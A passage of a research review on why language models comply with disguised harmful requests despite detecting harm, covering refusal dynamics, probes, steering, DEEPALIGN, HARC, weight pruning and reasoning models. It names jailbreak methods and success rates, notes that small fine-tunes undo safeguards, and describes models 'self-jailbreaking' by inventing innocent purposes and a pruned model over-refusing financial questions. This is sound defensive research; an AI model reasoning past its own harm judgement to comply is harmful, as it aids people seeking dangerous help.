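In judging mode, a model gives its verdict in one or a few tokens, so the harm signal has to determine the output only once, right after the prompt. An answer takes hundreds of tokens, and the model chooses each one based partly on what it has already written. This difference could lead a model to answer requests it would judge harmful, even if it recognised harm equally well in both modes.

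Greater length does not automatically make an answer less safe. Suppose a model has started to comply, and let q_t be the chance that it breaks off and refuses at token t. The chance that it finishes a harmful answer of n tokens is

P(finish) = (1 − q_1) × (1 − q_2) × … × (1 − q_n)

If q, the chance that the model breaks off at each token, stayed at 1 per cent, the model would finish only about 5 per cent of 300-token answers, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. Models finish many such answers, so q must be far below 1 per cent for most of the response. This is despite the fact that the model's own text often states the harm more plainly than the disguised request did, which we might expect to raise q. A compliant opening seems to make the model more likely to keep complying, and a verdict ends before this effect can build up.

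### Refusal training acts mainly on the opening

In *Align in Depth* (later published at the NDSS 2026 security conference as *Bleeding Pathways*), Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly this pressure builds. They fed harmful requests and prewritten harmful responses, one response token at a time, to two safety-trained models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat, and to the base model Llama-3-8B. At each step they recorded the log-perplexity of the next harmful token, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to that token.

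The first harmful token was the least likely, but once it was in the context, the following tokens became much more likely. The safety-trained Llama 3 assigned the second through eighth tokens of the harmful text about the same probability as the base model did, and sometimes a higher one. Refusal training seems to have done little to suppress a harmful response that has already begun.

The evidence is limited because the models did not write the harmful text themselves, and because the published comparison gives figures for harmless responses only in the base model. Chat training may make a model more certain of any well-formed answer, which could hide some suppression of harmful ones.

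### Does the harm signal fade or persist?

Zhang and colleagues also used probes to test whether the model can still distinguish harmful from harmless text as it writes. They used a model to rewrite harmful AdvBench requests as harmless ones with nearly the same wording, then disguised both versions in the same ways.

At the last prompt token of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, linear probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly when both were stated plainly. When both were disguised, accuracy fell to around 80 per cent. The disguised harmful requests were all ones the model went on to comply with, so the probes could still detect much of the distinction even when the model did not refuse.

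Researchers trained a separate probe at every layer and token position in the response. In the original model, the probes became less accurate as harmful responses continued past the point where they began to give usable detail. In the examples, that point came after about 16 tokens for requests disguised with FLRT, 44 with DRA and 187 with CodeAttack. Because each position had its own probe, a change in the direction that represents harm cannot by itself explain the drop in accuracy. However, text varies more at later positions, which can make any property harder to detect from a single token.

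*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It studied three kinds of disguised request that had succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Before the response began, each kind had a different pattern of scores on the harmfulness and refusal directions. In Llama, DAN prompts scored high on harmfulness and low on refusal, PAIR prompts scored low on harmfulness but high on refusal, and CodeAttack prompts scored like harmless prompts on both.

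The PAIR result conflicts with Weng and colleagues' finding that PAIR requests kept a fairly strong perception score while the MLPs wrote little refusal signal. The two studies used different measurements, and PAIR writes new prompts for each target, so the requests may have differed too. The PAIR result also shows that a refusal signal at the end of the prompt does not guarantee a refusal.

Chua and colleagues then built a second pair of directions from the response. They averaged the hidden states over the first 32 response tokens and computed

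harm direction = mean(harmful responses) − mean(harmless responses)

refusal direction = mean(refusals) − mean(harmful responses)

Chua and colleagues ablated the original refusal direction to obtain harmful responses to plain requests, which the models normally refuse. Responses to DAN and PAIR prompts scored about as high on the new harm direction as responses to plain harmful requests. CodeAttack responses scored lower, but still above harmless ones. They conclude that a model can detect harmful content while writing it, even when it did not detect the harm in the prompt.

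They also report that the refusal signal returns during the response, but too late to change it. This finding is less certain because the response directions for harm and refusal overlap. At layer 27, their cosine similarity was 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, so a response that moves towards harm will also tend to move towards refusal.

The two papers measured different things:

| | Signal fades | Signal persists |
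|---|---|---|
| Harmless comparison | Similar requests in the same disguise | Ordinary questions from a separate data set |
| Measurement | A new probe at each token and layer | Position along one direction per layer |
| Part of the response | Every token | Direction from the first 32 tokens, groups plotted at their peak token |
| Main layers | All 32 | Layer 27, with checks at other layers |

A signal that rises when the harm becomes explicit and then fades would produce both results. Chua and colleagues plotted each group at the token where its signal peaked, so their main figure shows that the signal becomes strong at some point in the response, but not whether it stays strong.

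The harmless comparisons also differ in difficulty. A direction fitted against responses to ordinary questions can reflect subject and phrasing as well as harm. Zhang and colleagues made the comparison harder by using harmless responses to similar requests in the same format. The signal that persists may separate dangerous subjects from everyday ones, while the signal that fades may reflect the finer difference between a harmful and a harmless response to nearly the same request.

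CodeAttack's signal may be weaker because its responses have long openings. A direction built from the first 32 tokens will fit a response poorly if the response contains no usable harmful content until token 187. Applying both measurements to the same complete responses would show how much of the disagreement remains.

### Training models to turn back

Both groups of researchers used their findings to design a training method. Zhang and colleagues' method, DEEPALIGN, teaches a model to recover after a harmful opening:

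1. Take a harmful request and a harmful response to it, along with the harmless rewrite of the request and the model's response to that.
2. Join the harmful request, the first tokens of the harmful response and the remainder of the harmless response, so that the text starts badly and then turns safe.
3. Using the original model, subtract the hidden states for this mixed text from those for the fully harmless conversation. The result, d, points towards safety.
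4. Train the model so that its own states on the mixed text point along d.

The loss has one term for the last few tokens of the harmful opening and one for the safe continuation:

loss = −α cos(h_opening, d_opening) − β cos(h_continuation, d_continuation)

A second loss keeps the states for harmless conversations close to those of the original model. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of AdvBench requests that received a harmful response fell from 89.8 to 0 per cent with CodeAttack, 93.7 to 0 with DRA, and 94.6 to 6.0 with FLRT. Refusals of harmless questions that sound harmful also fell slightly, from 11.9 to 10.1 per cent, so the model did not become more cautious in general.

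After training, probes could again separate harmful from harmless text late in the response. When Zhang and colleagues removed the loss term for the harmful opening, this separation shrank and CodeAttack succeeded 86.2 per cent of the time. This link between separation and safety fits the idea that models continue partly because they stop detecting the harm in their own text. But the loss function also trains the safe continuation directly, so better detection may not be what made the models safer.

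Chua and colleagues' method, HARC, pushes the harm and refusal scores up together on harmful requests. With p_harm and p_refusal as the cosine similarities to the two directions, the loss is

loss = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refusal)

where m is 0.5. If p_harm is 0.4 and p_refusal is 0.1, the loss is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, and most of the correction goes to refusal. For harmless requests, the loss penalises any positive score. The same losses apply to the average state over the first 32 response tokens. Further terms train the model to write refusals and to leave harmless answers unchanged.

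This loss raises the harmfulness and refusal scores separately and does not make one depend on the other, although the method's full name refers to "coupling" them. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the coupling is indirect. It arises during training, as they recompute the directions from the changing model.

The table compares HARC with ordinary refusal training on the same data. The second column averages four kinds of disguise.

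| Model and training | Harmful answers to disguised requests | Harmful answers, CodeAttack only | Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary refusal training | 15.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HARC | 9.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 63.2% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary refusal training | 25.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
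| Qwen2.5-7B, HARC | 13.3% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

Ordinary training achieved about 80 per cent of HARC's reduction in harmful answers in Llama and 75 per cent in Qwen. HARC's advantage was clearer on harmless prompts, which the models refused less often after HARC but more than twice as often after ordinary training.

The results also provide little evidence about whether the signal in the response is what stops a harmful answer. Versions of HARC trained only on the prompt, or only on the response, reduced average harm about as much as the full method. Training on both mainly reduced needless refusals. Anyone who can retrain the model can also easily undo the safeguard, since about 160 harmful examples were enough to break it.

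CodeAttack remained the hardest disguise for HARC, but DEEPALIGN reduced CodeAttack's success to zero. This may be because DEEPALIGN trains on text that has already turned harmful, and CodeAttack's harm appears late. However, the two papers used different Llama versions, requests and graders, so their results are not directly comparable.

### Steering once or at every step

Training changes a model permanently, so it cannot show when an unmodified model decides to refuse. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied this timing by steering Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. In all but the first of its 19 layers, each token passes through only six of 128 alternative MLPs.

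One such model refuses harmful requests less reliably in Indian languages than in English, though it seemed to detect the harm in both. At layer 11, the English harm direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the directions for five Indian languages. But the difference between the hidden states of refused and answered requests was nearly at right angles to the harm direction in every layer, and it was largest near the end of the network.

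In the first experiment, the harm direction was added once, at layer 10, and the log-probability of refusal tokens was tracked through the later layers of the same forward pass.

| Layer | Without steering | With steering | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −6.05 | −4.35 | +1.70 |
| 12 | −10.60 | −8.98 | +1.62 |
| 14 | −17.51 | −16.89 | +0.62 |
| 18 (output) | −38.39 | −39.70 | −1.31 |

A rise of 1.70 nats (natural-log units) multiplies the probability by about 5.5. Almost all of the effect remains at layer 12 in Kompella and Mahajan's figures, although they write that it decays within about two layers. It has shrunk by layer 14, and at the output, refusal is less likely than without steering.

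In the second experiment, adding the direction at layer 10 every time the model generated a token turned 65 per cent of harmful answers into refusals, with a 95 per cent interval from 50 to 78. The model refused only 4 per cent of harmless requests under the same steering, and a random direction of the same size produced refusals in about 13 per cent of the harmful cases. In a sweep over layers, steering at every step restored 93 per cent of refusals from layer 8 but only 29 per cent from layer 14.

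Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model reaches a refusal over the course of generation rather than in a single pass. The evidence is suggestive, but the first experiment measures the probability of refusal tokens at one position, whereas the second counts refusals in complete responses. A log-probability of −38 is a chance of about 2 in 10^17, so no modest intervention could have made the model refuse at that position. If that position was the end of the prompt, the model would have been about to write its reasoning anyway, not a refusal.

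Repeated steering is also a much larger intervention in total. A better comparison would be to steer only the first 1, 10 or 100 tokens, let the model finish each response, and count the refusals. If steering the first few tokens worked as well as steering all of them, the decision would come early after all.

Steering only the tokens before the question was enough to change Qwen2's verdict in Zhao and colleagues' reply inversion task, so a verdict does not seem to need the harm signal repeated at many steps. If refusal in other models depends on the signal at many steps, as it may in Sarvam-30B, disguised requests would have far more opportunities to interfere with an answer than with a verdict. Nobody has tested this by steering the same model both when it gives a verdict and when it answers.

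### Equal failure rates with different time courses

Two models may answer the same share of disguised requests but differ in when refusal could have prevailed. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, looked for such differences in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They tested each model with three kinds of disguise and 60 harmful requests per combination. At every step they computed a margin from the model's scores for two lists of words:

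S_t = mean score of compliance words − mean score of refusal words

The margin is positive when the model favors words such as "Sure" and negative when it favors words such as "Sorry".

With DeepInception, Llama answered 55.0 per cent of the requests harmfully and Qwen 58.3 per cent. In Llama, the average margin over the response separated successful from failed disguises with an AUROC of 0.934, and the failed ones left a clear trace of refusal as the response unfolded. In Qwen, successes and failures looked much the same on this measure, with an AUROC of only 0.574.

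However, the measurement may have failed for Qwen. Park and colleagues compared the margin with a refusal direction in the hidden states. The two agreed strongly in Llama, but the relationship was reversed for Qwen with DeepInception. A word list that suits one model may miss how another refuses.

Their most striking comparison is weaker than it looks. To make models comparable, they place the successful requests on a scale where 0 is the average for all harmful requests and 1 is the average for harmless requests in the same disguise:

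position = (successful − all harmful) / (harmless − all harmful)

For the average margin during the response, Llama with DeepInception has a position of 0.84. Mistral with GCG, a method that adds optimised strings, has a position of −0.17, although its failure rate is almost the same, at 56.7 per cent. The signs differ because Mistral's harmless requests had a lower margin than its harmful ones (−0.52 against 0.16), so a higher margin gives a lower position. The published values imply that in both cases the successful requests leaned more towards compliance than the average harmful request.

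In this study, most of what could be predicted from the margin about whether a harmful request would succeed was already predictable before the response began. Within each of the 12 combinations of model and disguise, the margin just before the response predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.705. Averaging the margin over the first five tokens raised this only to 0.717, and using the whole response raised it to 0.750. Across all 720 harmful requests, the AUROC rose more, from 0.680 before the response to 0.771 over the first five tokens, but these figures mix models and disguises with very different success rates.

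Park and colleagues built a defence that stops a response if refusal words have not overtaken compliance words within the first five tokens. It cut the success rate of disguised harmful requests from 39.6 to 13.1 per cent. It stopped no ordinary harmless questions, but it stopped 46 per cent of harmless requests in the same disguises, so it reacts partly to the format.

Ordinary answers should not favour refusal words, so the rule should have stopped them too. It did not, which suggests that the margin often becomes negative in harmless text as well. With GCG, responses to harmless requests had a negative average margin in three of the four models. A negative margin is therefore not a reliable sign that a model has turned towards refusal.

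In Llama, the margin tended to change one token before the refusal direction in the hidden states did. Park and colleagues suggest that the model writes a word and the hidden states then respond to it. The signals that Chua and colleagues found during the response may likewise partly reflect text already written, rather than a judgement that could have prevented it.

### Models that reason before they answer

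A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, so it can judge the request in the same run, and that judgement then becomes part of the input for every later token. If models answer requests they can recognize as harmful only because a verdict reached in a separate run is unavailable when they answer, reasoning models should do this much less often.

Reasoning alone did not reliably stop DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, from answering disguised harmful requests. In tests by Ding and colleagues, these requests succeeded 84 per cent of the time on average when the model had no defence, and none succeeded with the SAGE prompt. Because SAGE prompts the model to refuse as well as to judge, the result does not show whether the undefended model failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and answered anyway.

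Reasoning can even make a model less safe. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested four Qwen3 models that let users turn written reasoning on or off. GPT-4.1 rated the models' responses to harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that scored at least 3.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% | 15.7% |
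| Qwen3-32B | 7.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% | 14.1% |

The parameters are the same in both columns, so further training cannot explain the increase. Yan and colleagues observed that the models often focused on how to fulfil the request and stopped considering whether they should.

The kind of reasoning seems to matter more than its length. Yan and colleagues inserted a sentence that committed the model to an easy style of thinking, such as seeking confirmation without checking the logic. This raised the rate of harmful responses by about 10 percentage points on average across eight models. Training the models on mathematics solutions in this style also raised the rate in all eight, while training them on solutions of similar length without it lowered the rate in five.

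#### What changes inside the model

Yan and colleagues used probes to look for the cause in Qwen3-4B. Harmful and harmless requests were easy to separate with reasoning on or off, but they came from different data sets, so differences in style may have made them easier to separate. With reasoning off, refused and answered requests were also separable in the later layers, especially at the marker that ends the user's turn and in the empty space where the reasoning would have been. With reasoning on, refused and answered requests overlapped when Yan and colleagues averaged over the reasoning tokens.

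This pattern fits a model that still detects the harm but has not decided whether to refuse. But the averaging could hide a decision made late in the reasoning. A probe at each sentence would show whether refused and answered requests become distinguishable just before the answer begins.

Yan and colleagues also identified attention heads that may support refusal when reasoning is off. For the first token of the response, these heads attend strongly to the empty reasoning space. With reasoning on, the example head (the 16th in layer 10) instead attends to the marker that introduces the assistant's turn. Removing the heads lowered the refusal probe's score more than removing random heads did. They describe this as a lower refusal rate, but the figure shows probe scores, so the effect on written refusals remains untested.

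#### Whether the judgement reaches the answer

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) provides more direct evidence on whether a written judgement carries over. Yong and Bach tested open-weight models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 313 plain harmful requests. The models' developers had trained them to reason about subjects such as mathematics and code. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5 per cent of the requests; afterwards, they did so for 60 to 95 per cent. The threshold for a harmful answer was 2 on a scale from 1 (completely safe) to 5, so some of these answers may have been only mildly harmful.

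When Yong and Bach added a question asking whether each request was safe, the reasoning models labelled 95 to 99 per cent of the requests unsafe. Like Ding and colleagues' test, this one included no harmless requests to check for false alarms. The models' reasoning is better evidence, because nothing in the prompt asked them to judge safety there.

In "self-jailbreaking", a model reasons its way out of refusing, for example by inventing a harmless purpose that the user never mentioned. This occurred before 20 to 60 per cent of the harmful answers, depending on the model. In more than 85 per cent of these cases, the model had also written that the request was harmful or illegal. If that share holds for every model, roughly a sixth to a half of all harmful answers came after the model had explicitly recognised the harm in the same run.

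This fits the description "the model knew and answered anyway" more closely than any result from separate judging and answering runs. But after identifying the harm, the model often departed from that judgement by writing reasons why the request might be acceptable, and the answer may have followed from those reasons.

Yong and Bach also tested whether the hidden states changed. They found one direction for compliance and another for perceived harmfulness in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model from which s1.1-7B was trained, and applied both to s1.1-7B. In one long example, sentences that excused the request coincided with lower perceived harm and greater compliance. Adding the harmfulness direction immediately after such sentences could restore refusals, which suggests that the loss of perceived harm helps cause the model to answer.

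The reasoning is probably not the only cause. At the last prompt token, before writing any reasoning, s1.1-7B already scored much higher on the compliance direction than the original Qwen model. Its training had already made it more likely to comply, and some of the excuses may reflect that tendency without strengthening it.

Developers can repair much of the damage. When Yong and Bach added 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training data, the model refused more than 95 per cent of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability. Together with the SAGE result for DeepSeek-R1, this suggests that a model's judgement that a request is harmful can determine its answer when the model is prompted or trained to act on that judgement.

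Sarvam-30B may fit the same account. Kompella and Mahajan steered it at every step, including while it was reasoning, so the added harm signal could have worked by changing what the model wrote about the request. To test this, researchers could record the reasoning from steered runs that ended in refusal, insert it into unsteered runs, and let the model write only the answer. If the model still refused, the written reasoning would be enough to produce the refusal. If it complied, the refusal would depend on a signal in the hidden states that the words alone do not restore.

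## Whether harmful text is produced by different components from those that detect it

A model uses the same parameters to judge a request and to answer it, but an individual parameter may matter to only one of those tasks. If writing harmful text and recognising harm depend on different parameters, researchers should be able to damage one ability and leave the other intact. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers searched for individual weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that harmful answers depend on, and pruned them (set them to zero).

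### Finding the weights

Orgad and colleagues first disabled refusal in a copy of each model and collected its answers to 412 harmful AdvBench requests. With L as the negative log-probability of such an answer, they gave every weight W in the original model the score

score = W × ∂L/∂W

and averaged it over the answers. The derivative ∂L/∂W is the rate at which L changes as W increases, so setting W to zero changes L by about −W × ∂L/∂W. If a weight is 0.5 and its derivative is −0.2, the score is −0.1. Removing that weight raises L by roughly 0.1, which makes the harmful answer less likely. The weights with the most negative scores therefore do the most to support harmful answers.

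Many of these weights also help produce ordinary text. To protect them, the researchers scored every weight again on 412 harmless instructions from Alpaca, ignoring the sign, and exempted the highest-scoring ones from pruning. They pruned what was left, about 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of all parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with eight billion parameters.

Pruning random weights of similar size in the same parts of the model changed neither harmfulness nor general ability. Pruning the next-ranked weights reduced harm less than pruning the top-ranked ones, although the difference was modest in Llama. The researchers also used the same procedure to prune the weights behind correct answers to trivia questions. Harmful answers then deteriorated at roughly the same rate as factual accuracy, so the method does not isolate every ability it targets.

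### What pruning removed

A pruned model might produce harmful text less often only because it refuses more often. In the hardest test, Orgad and colleagues therefore also disabled refusal and supplied the opening words of a compliant answer. The StrongREJECT classifier scored the responses from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully compliant and useful to the person asking).

Pruning lowered Llama's average score in this test from 0.67 to 0.35 on 150 requests from HEx-PHI, a collection not used to choose the weights. After pruning, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.13 and Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.46. Pruning worked better on AdvBench requests, which came from the same collection as the pruning data. It reduced harm by 82 per cent in Llama, 95 per cent in Qwen2.5-14B and 91 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B, while scores on trivia questions fell by at most five percentage points. The two tests may have used different pruning settings,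 but the weights seem to matter less for unfamiliar requests. Under five other attacks, the reductions in harm ranged from 32 to more than 99 per cent.

Pruned models that could not refuse often wrote repetitive or incoherent text in response to harmful requests, while their answers to trivia questions stayed coherent. General ability fell slightly on most benchmarks, with the largest drop in instruction following. Llama also refused 70.1 per cent of harmless questions about financial advice after pruning, up from 2.3 per cent before, a side effect the benchmarks missed. The researchers acknowledge that some of the pruned weights must normally suppress refusal, so the pruned weights do more than produce harmful text.

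### Whether detection survives

The same researchers asked the pruned models whether AdvBench requests were harmful, and separately asked them to explain the harm. They included harmless versions of the requests, which Ding and colleagues' test of judging lacked. The table gives the results for two of the models. For the "after" figures, the researchers supplied the start of the response, except in the rows on refusals and general ability.

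| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, before | After | Qwen2.5-14B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests labelled harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests labelled harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Refused to give a yes/no label | 2% | 18% | 0% | 91% |
| Refused to explain the harm | 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |
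| Trivia questions answered correctly | 68% | 64% | 69% | 65% |
| Average on six reasoning benchmarks | 63% | 58% | 66% | 62% |

The models could still detect harmful requests, but less accurately. Balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on harmful and on harmless requests) fell from 98.5 to 84 per cent for Llama and from 99.5 to 89 per cent for Qwen, where guessing would score 50. Llama's decline came entirely from labelling harmless requests as harmful, which fits its new caution about financial advice. The ability was also hard to elicit, since Qwen refused to label 91 per cent of the requests until the researchers supplied a neutral opening that led straight to the verdict.

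The quality of the explanations fell much less than the harm score, even though the explanations, like the harmful answers, are long texts about harm. This is evidence against the possibility that harmful answering was damaged more than labelling simply because it is more fragile. A harmful answer is much longer than a label, so slight damage might otherwise have shown up only in the answer.

Damaging detection without affecting harmful answers would be stronger evidence. Orgad and colleagues could not do this in Llama, because trivia accuracy and coherence collapsed along with detection. They succeeded in Qwen2.5-14B, which then labelled none of the harmful requests harmful. But it still refused 81 per cent of them, and its explanations of why they were harmful scored 4.5 out of 5, so it probably still recognised the harm. The scoring method selects weights that make a particular output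 likely, so it may have found weights for answering "yes" rather than weights for detecting harm.

Detection and refusal were more closely linked. Pruning the weights that support refusal reduced the share of harmful requests that Qwen labelled correctly from 99 to 63 per cent. Llorente-Saguer, by contrast, found that removing a refusal direction barely affected how well a probe could separate harmful from harmless requests. The two results are compatible if these interventions damage the model's ability to report the distinction more than the internal distinction itself.

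The sets of weights for harmful answers, refusal, detection and explanation overlapped little. Jaccard similarity, the number of shared weights divided by the number in at least one of the two sets, was below 0.033 for every pair. For comparison, two sets of 100 weights with six in common would score 6/194, or 0.031. The abilities are not independent despite this small overlap, because pruning the refusal weights affected detection.

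The results support the view that recognising harm and producing harmful text depend on partly separate weights. But none of the detection tests used disguised requests, so the results do not show that a pruned model could still identify the requests that create the discrimination-generation gap.

### One mechanism for several kinds of harm

The researchers tested whether different kinds of harmful answer depend on the same weights. They selected weights using one category of request, such as malware, pruned them, and tested the model on another category, such as hate speech. They removed requests that belonged to both. Pruning for one category substantially reduced harm in almost every other, even with refusal disabled. The weights selected for different harmful categories also overlapped considerably, but hardly any of them were among the weights for trivia answers.

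Trivia answers are a weak comparison because they are much shorter than harmful instructions and differ in form as well as content. Exempting the weights that matter for Alpaca instructions partly solves this problem. Harmless answers that match the harmful ones in length and layout would test more strictly whether the shared weights are specific to harmful content or to a style of response.

The separation between harmful and ordinary text seems to develop during safety training. When the researchers supplied the start of a harmful answer and allowed a loss of up to five points on trivia, pruning reduced harm by 92.2 per cent in the instruction-tuned Llama and by 47.5 per cent in its base model. They also tested OLMo-3-7B at different stages of training, with refusal disabled and a loss of up to ten points allowed. Pruning removed 38.5 per cent of the harm after the model had learned from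 example conversations, and 94.1 per cent after the next stage, which trains the model to prefer better responses over worse ones. OLMo's developers changed more than safety between these stages, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the increase.

Pruned models still had the underlying knowledge, since training them on 30 harmful examples largely restored harmful answers. Some of these answers, however, imitated the form of instructions without usable detail. The selected weights cannot produce harmful text on their own, because a model that keeps only those weights cannot function. Much of the harmful behaviour depends on both these weights and the general language abilities that the procedure deliberately left alone.

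### Following a harmful prompt through the network

Pruning identifies weights that an ability needs, but not the order in which a model uses them. In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, Ganguli and Moraffah (2026) proposed an order after studying six Qwen and Llama models with one to seven billion parameters. In their account, early layers detect harm in the prompt, and MLPs in late layers produce both the harmful output and a signal of harm. A sparse set of neurons (single entries in an MLP's vectors) in the last layer then acts as a gate between complying and refusing.

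Their method, causal mediation analysis, uses interchange to measure how much of the effect of changing a prompt passes through one component. They used pairs of prompts that differ by a few words, such as requests for a tutorial on making a bomb and on making a book. They copied one component's activity from the harmless run into the harmful one and compared the probabilities of the next token:

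indirect effect = |P_harmful − P_harmless| − |P_replaced − P_harmless|

where P_replaced comes from the harmful run after the copy, and |P − Q| is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all tokens.

Suppose the response can begin only with "Sure" or "Sorry". The model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for the book prompt, and 0.2 and 0.8 for the bomb prompt. The distance between the two runs is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. Copying one MLP's output from the book run into the bomb run changes the bomb run's probabilities to 0.5 and 0.5, which reduces the distance to 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The indirect effect is 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6, so half the difference between the prompts passes through that MLP.

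In this example, the MLP's usual output on the bomb prompt makes the model refuse, and replacing it makes the model more willing to comply. A component with a positive indirect effect can therefore be one that supports refusal. Ganguli and Moraffah treat positive values as contributions to harmful output, although their harmful prompts are undisguised requests that instruction-tuned models usually refuse. In a base model, which may answer both prompts, the effect could reflect only the difference in topic between bombs and books.

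#### What the measurements support

The largest positive effects were in late layers, mainly from MLPs, and reached about 0.15 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.05 in Llama-3.2-3B, both instruction-tuned. Most attention blocks had effects close to zero. This is consistent with Weng and colleagues' finding that late MLPs write most of the refusal signal. If the positive effects reflect refusal, the two studies may have measured much the same thing.

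The evidence for the other steps is weaker. The claim about early layers rests on strongly negative effects in the first attention layer, which mean that copying activity from the harmless run moved the output further from the harmless output. This shows that the swap disrupted later processing, but it would do so even if the first layer carried only information unrelated to harm. No probe or judging question tested whether these layers register harm.

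The neuron results also don't suggest that a few neurons control the output. Ganguli and Moraffah replaced small blocks of neighbouring neurons and found effects of around one ten-thousandth, with no statistically significant peak in most models. We would expect small effects everywhere if the function were distributed over many neurons. Ganguli and Moraffah infer that a few neurons control the output, but replacing the blocks that contain those neurons should then have had a large effect.

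The whole-layer results also don't match the paper's description of the intervention, which replaces every hidden state at a layer with the corresponding state from the harmless prompt. If the tokens line up, all later layers should then compute exactly what they compute for the harmless prompt, and the indirect effect should equal the full distance between the runs at every layer. Instead, the reported effects are near zero in the middle layers and negative in the last. Either the intervention must have changed less than the description implies, or the hidden states from the two prompts did not correspond.

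The one prompt pair reported in detail adds to the doubt. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, replacing layer 22 on the bomb and book prompts had an indirect effect of 0.26 and changed the most likely next token from "calor" to "shelter". Replacing layer 27, the last layer, had an indirect effect of −0.08. Ganguli and Moraffah describe the changes as bypassing safety guardrails, but neither word would begin a refusal or a tutorial. Since "calor" was the top choice even before the intervention, the model may not have received the prompt in the format it was trained on.

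Even with these problems fixed, the design could compare attention with MLPs and early layers with late ones, but it could not show whether different components detect harm and produce harmful text. To test that, researchers would need to apply the same replacements in judging mode and measure the verdict. They would also need to use disguised requests that the model answers, and to examine the response beyond its next token, because that token alone cannot show whether the text becomes harmful.

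The pruning study suggests that harmful generation does not depend mainly on late layers. When Orgad and colleagues pruned only the selected weights in the second half of Llama-3.1-8B, the harm score stayed at 0.67. Pruning those in the first half reduced it to 0.41. In both Qwen models, pruning only one half of the network did not reproduce the full effect. Refusal was much easier to localise. Pruning refusal weights in five to seven consecutive layers, around the middle of the network or somewhat later, removed refusal as well as pruning them everywhere. If anything in these models resembles a gate, these layers are a better candidate than the last layer.

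### Judging and producing in arithmetic and factual recall

Tasks unrelated to safety can show whether judging and producing usually depend on separate components. In arithmetic, models often compute a sum correctly but fail to notice a wrong one, the reverse of detecting a harmful request and still answering it. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) traced this failure to the order of processing in four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. They gave the models short worked problems such as "5 + 8 = 16" and asked whether the solution was valid. Qwen2.5-1.5B classified both the right and the wrong version of a problem accurately in about 60 per cent of cases, compared with 99 per cent for its mathematical variant.

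Using patching, Bertolazzi and colleagues showed that a model's verdict on a solution depends on what they call consistency heads, attention heads in the lower and middle layers that check whether the numbers in the solution match one another. The models compute the sum mainly in higher layers, so the check takes place before the correct result is fully available. When the researchers added hidden states from later layers to earlier ones, the models detected errors much better, which effectively closed the gap between computing the sum and checking it.

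The researchers' causal explanation for this gap between two abilities is that one component needs information that another has not yet produced. A similar delay may explain Frank's results with encoded requests, where signs of harm appeared only after the layer with the proposed gate head. Nobody has shown that ordinary disguises delay recognition like this.

Factual recall resembles the safety gap more closely, because models judge facts better than they produce them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models from four families on 150 invented facts and tested whether they could state each fact and whether they could tell it from a false version. All the models learned to verify the facts before they could state them. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to state the original ones collapsed, while their ability to verify them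 declined more gradually.

Training could also change what a model produced without a matching change in what it accepted. After Davidson and colleagues trained models to give a new answer to a factual question, the models gave that answer when asked openly, but accepted both the new answer and the old one when asked to verify them. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that training on harmful examples made models comply with harmful requests but left their internal harm scores almost unchanged.

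This evidence concerns training and does not show where either ability is located inside the model. Verification may come first simply because choosing between true and false is easier than producing the one correct name out of many. Davidson and colleagues call for research into the mechanism.

A gap between what a model can recognise and what it writes can also arise without separate components. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) demonstrates this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The researchers trained Pythia-1B to tell valid routes from invalid ones by how much training had changed the probability it assigned to each. The model learned to do this accurately but could not generate a single valid route. Its judgements and its output came from the same probabilities. If training raises the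 probability of a correct route from one in a billion to three in a billion, that increase is enough to identify the route, but the model will still almost never write it.

Other models have components that are especially important for checking. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that disabling as few as three attention heads could stop a reasoning model from verifying its own answers, though the researchers do not claim to have found the whole mechanism. Separate components are therefore common enough to be a plausible explanation for a gap between detecting harmful text and producing it, but each case needs its own evidence from interventions.

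### Where the comparison with safety fails

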